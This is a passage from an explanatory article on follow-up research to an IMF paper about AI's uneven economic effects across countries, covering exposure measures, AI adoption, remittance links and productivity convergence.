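The IMF continued to discuss the subject, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a panel with the paper's title on 15 April 2026. This was probably the same event as that day's forum, the IMF's *AI and the Resilience Gap* (2026), which was about countries' growing dependence on a few advanced AI models and on computing power concentrated in a few places. Central Banking's *Global AI imbalances expected to hit emerging markets hardest* reports that two of the speakers at a panel on AI and resilience that day, Bo Li of the IMF and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the risk that uneven adoption would hurt wages and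 tax revenues most in emerging markets.

In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, slightly more than the paper's high scenario, which works out at about 0.4 points a year. She saw no apparent effect on the overall job market, but cited IMF research from Asia and the Pacific in which demand for workers in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 10%. She also warned that disappointing revenues at AI companies could cause a market fall with losses around the world, a risk the 2025 scenarios do not include.

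### Later evidence on exposure and catching up

In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) measured AI exposure in 141 countries with a different set of occupational scores. They too found that richer countries were more exposed. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scored 0.14. The share of workers in white-collar jobs explained 91% of the variation.

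They also compared exposure with actual use of AI, which Cerutti and colleagues had not done. Countries with higher exposure used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT more, and had more users of generative AI in Microsoft's data. A 0.10 increase in exposure was associated with about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. But once they accounted for income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure added almost nothing to their predictions. The comparison supports the expectation that rich countries will adopt AI faster, but it cannot separate exposure from the other advantages of being rich, and chatbot use is not the same as higher productivity. The study has no estimate for China, where the 2025 result depends heavily on exposure.

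Murugan and colleagues identified remittances from workers abroad as another link between countries, one that the 2025 paper does not consider. Tajikistan's own exposure is low, at 0.22, but in 2024 it received remittances equal to 47.9% of its GDP, mostly from Russia. Counting the exposure of the countries this money comes from raises Tajikistan's score to 0.30. If AI reduced the earnings of migrant workers in Russia, Tajik families would lose income even if nobody in Tajikistan used AI.

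Imam and Temple (2026) present the most direct challenge to the paper's emphasis on access in another IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*. They argue that whether poorer countries catch up depends less on access to AI than on their capacity to use new knowledge. Countries have closed gaps in capital and schooling more readily than gaps in productivity, and a technology can spread widely without making productivity converge. This fits Garcia Pascual's early finding that manufacturing productivity did not converge even among rich countries.

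Imam and Temple estimate that a country in the lowest productivity group would take about 65 years to leave that group if its human capital is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. The 2025 formula instead treats human capital as one of four parts of the preparedness index, and each increase in the index raises the gain from AI proportionally. If there is a threshold, a small improvement in education could help a country just below it a great deal but do little for one far below it.

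Imam and Temple also leave open whether AI will widen the gap at all. It may if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, as the 2025 formula implies. But if AI makes it cheaper to learn and to adapt technology in countries where skills are scarce, those countries could gain more than the rich ones.
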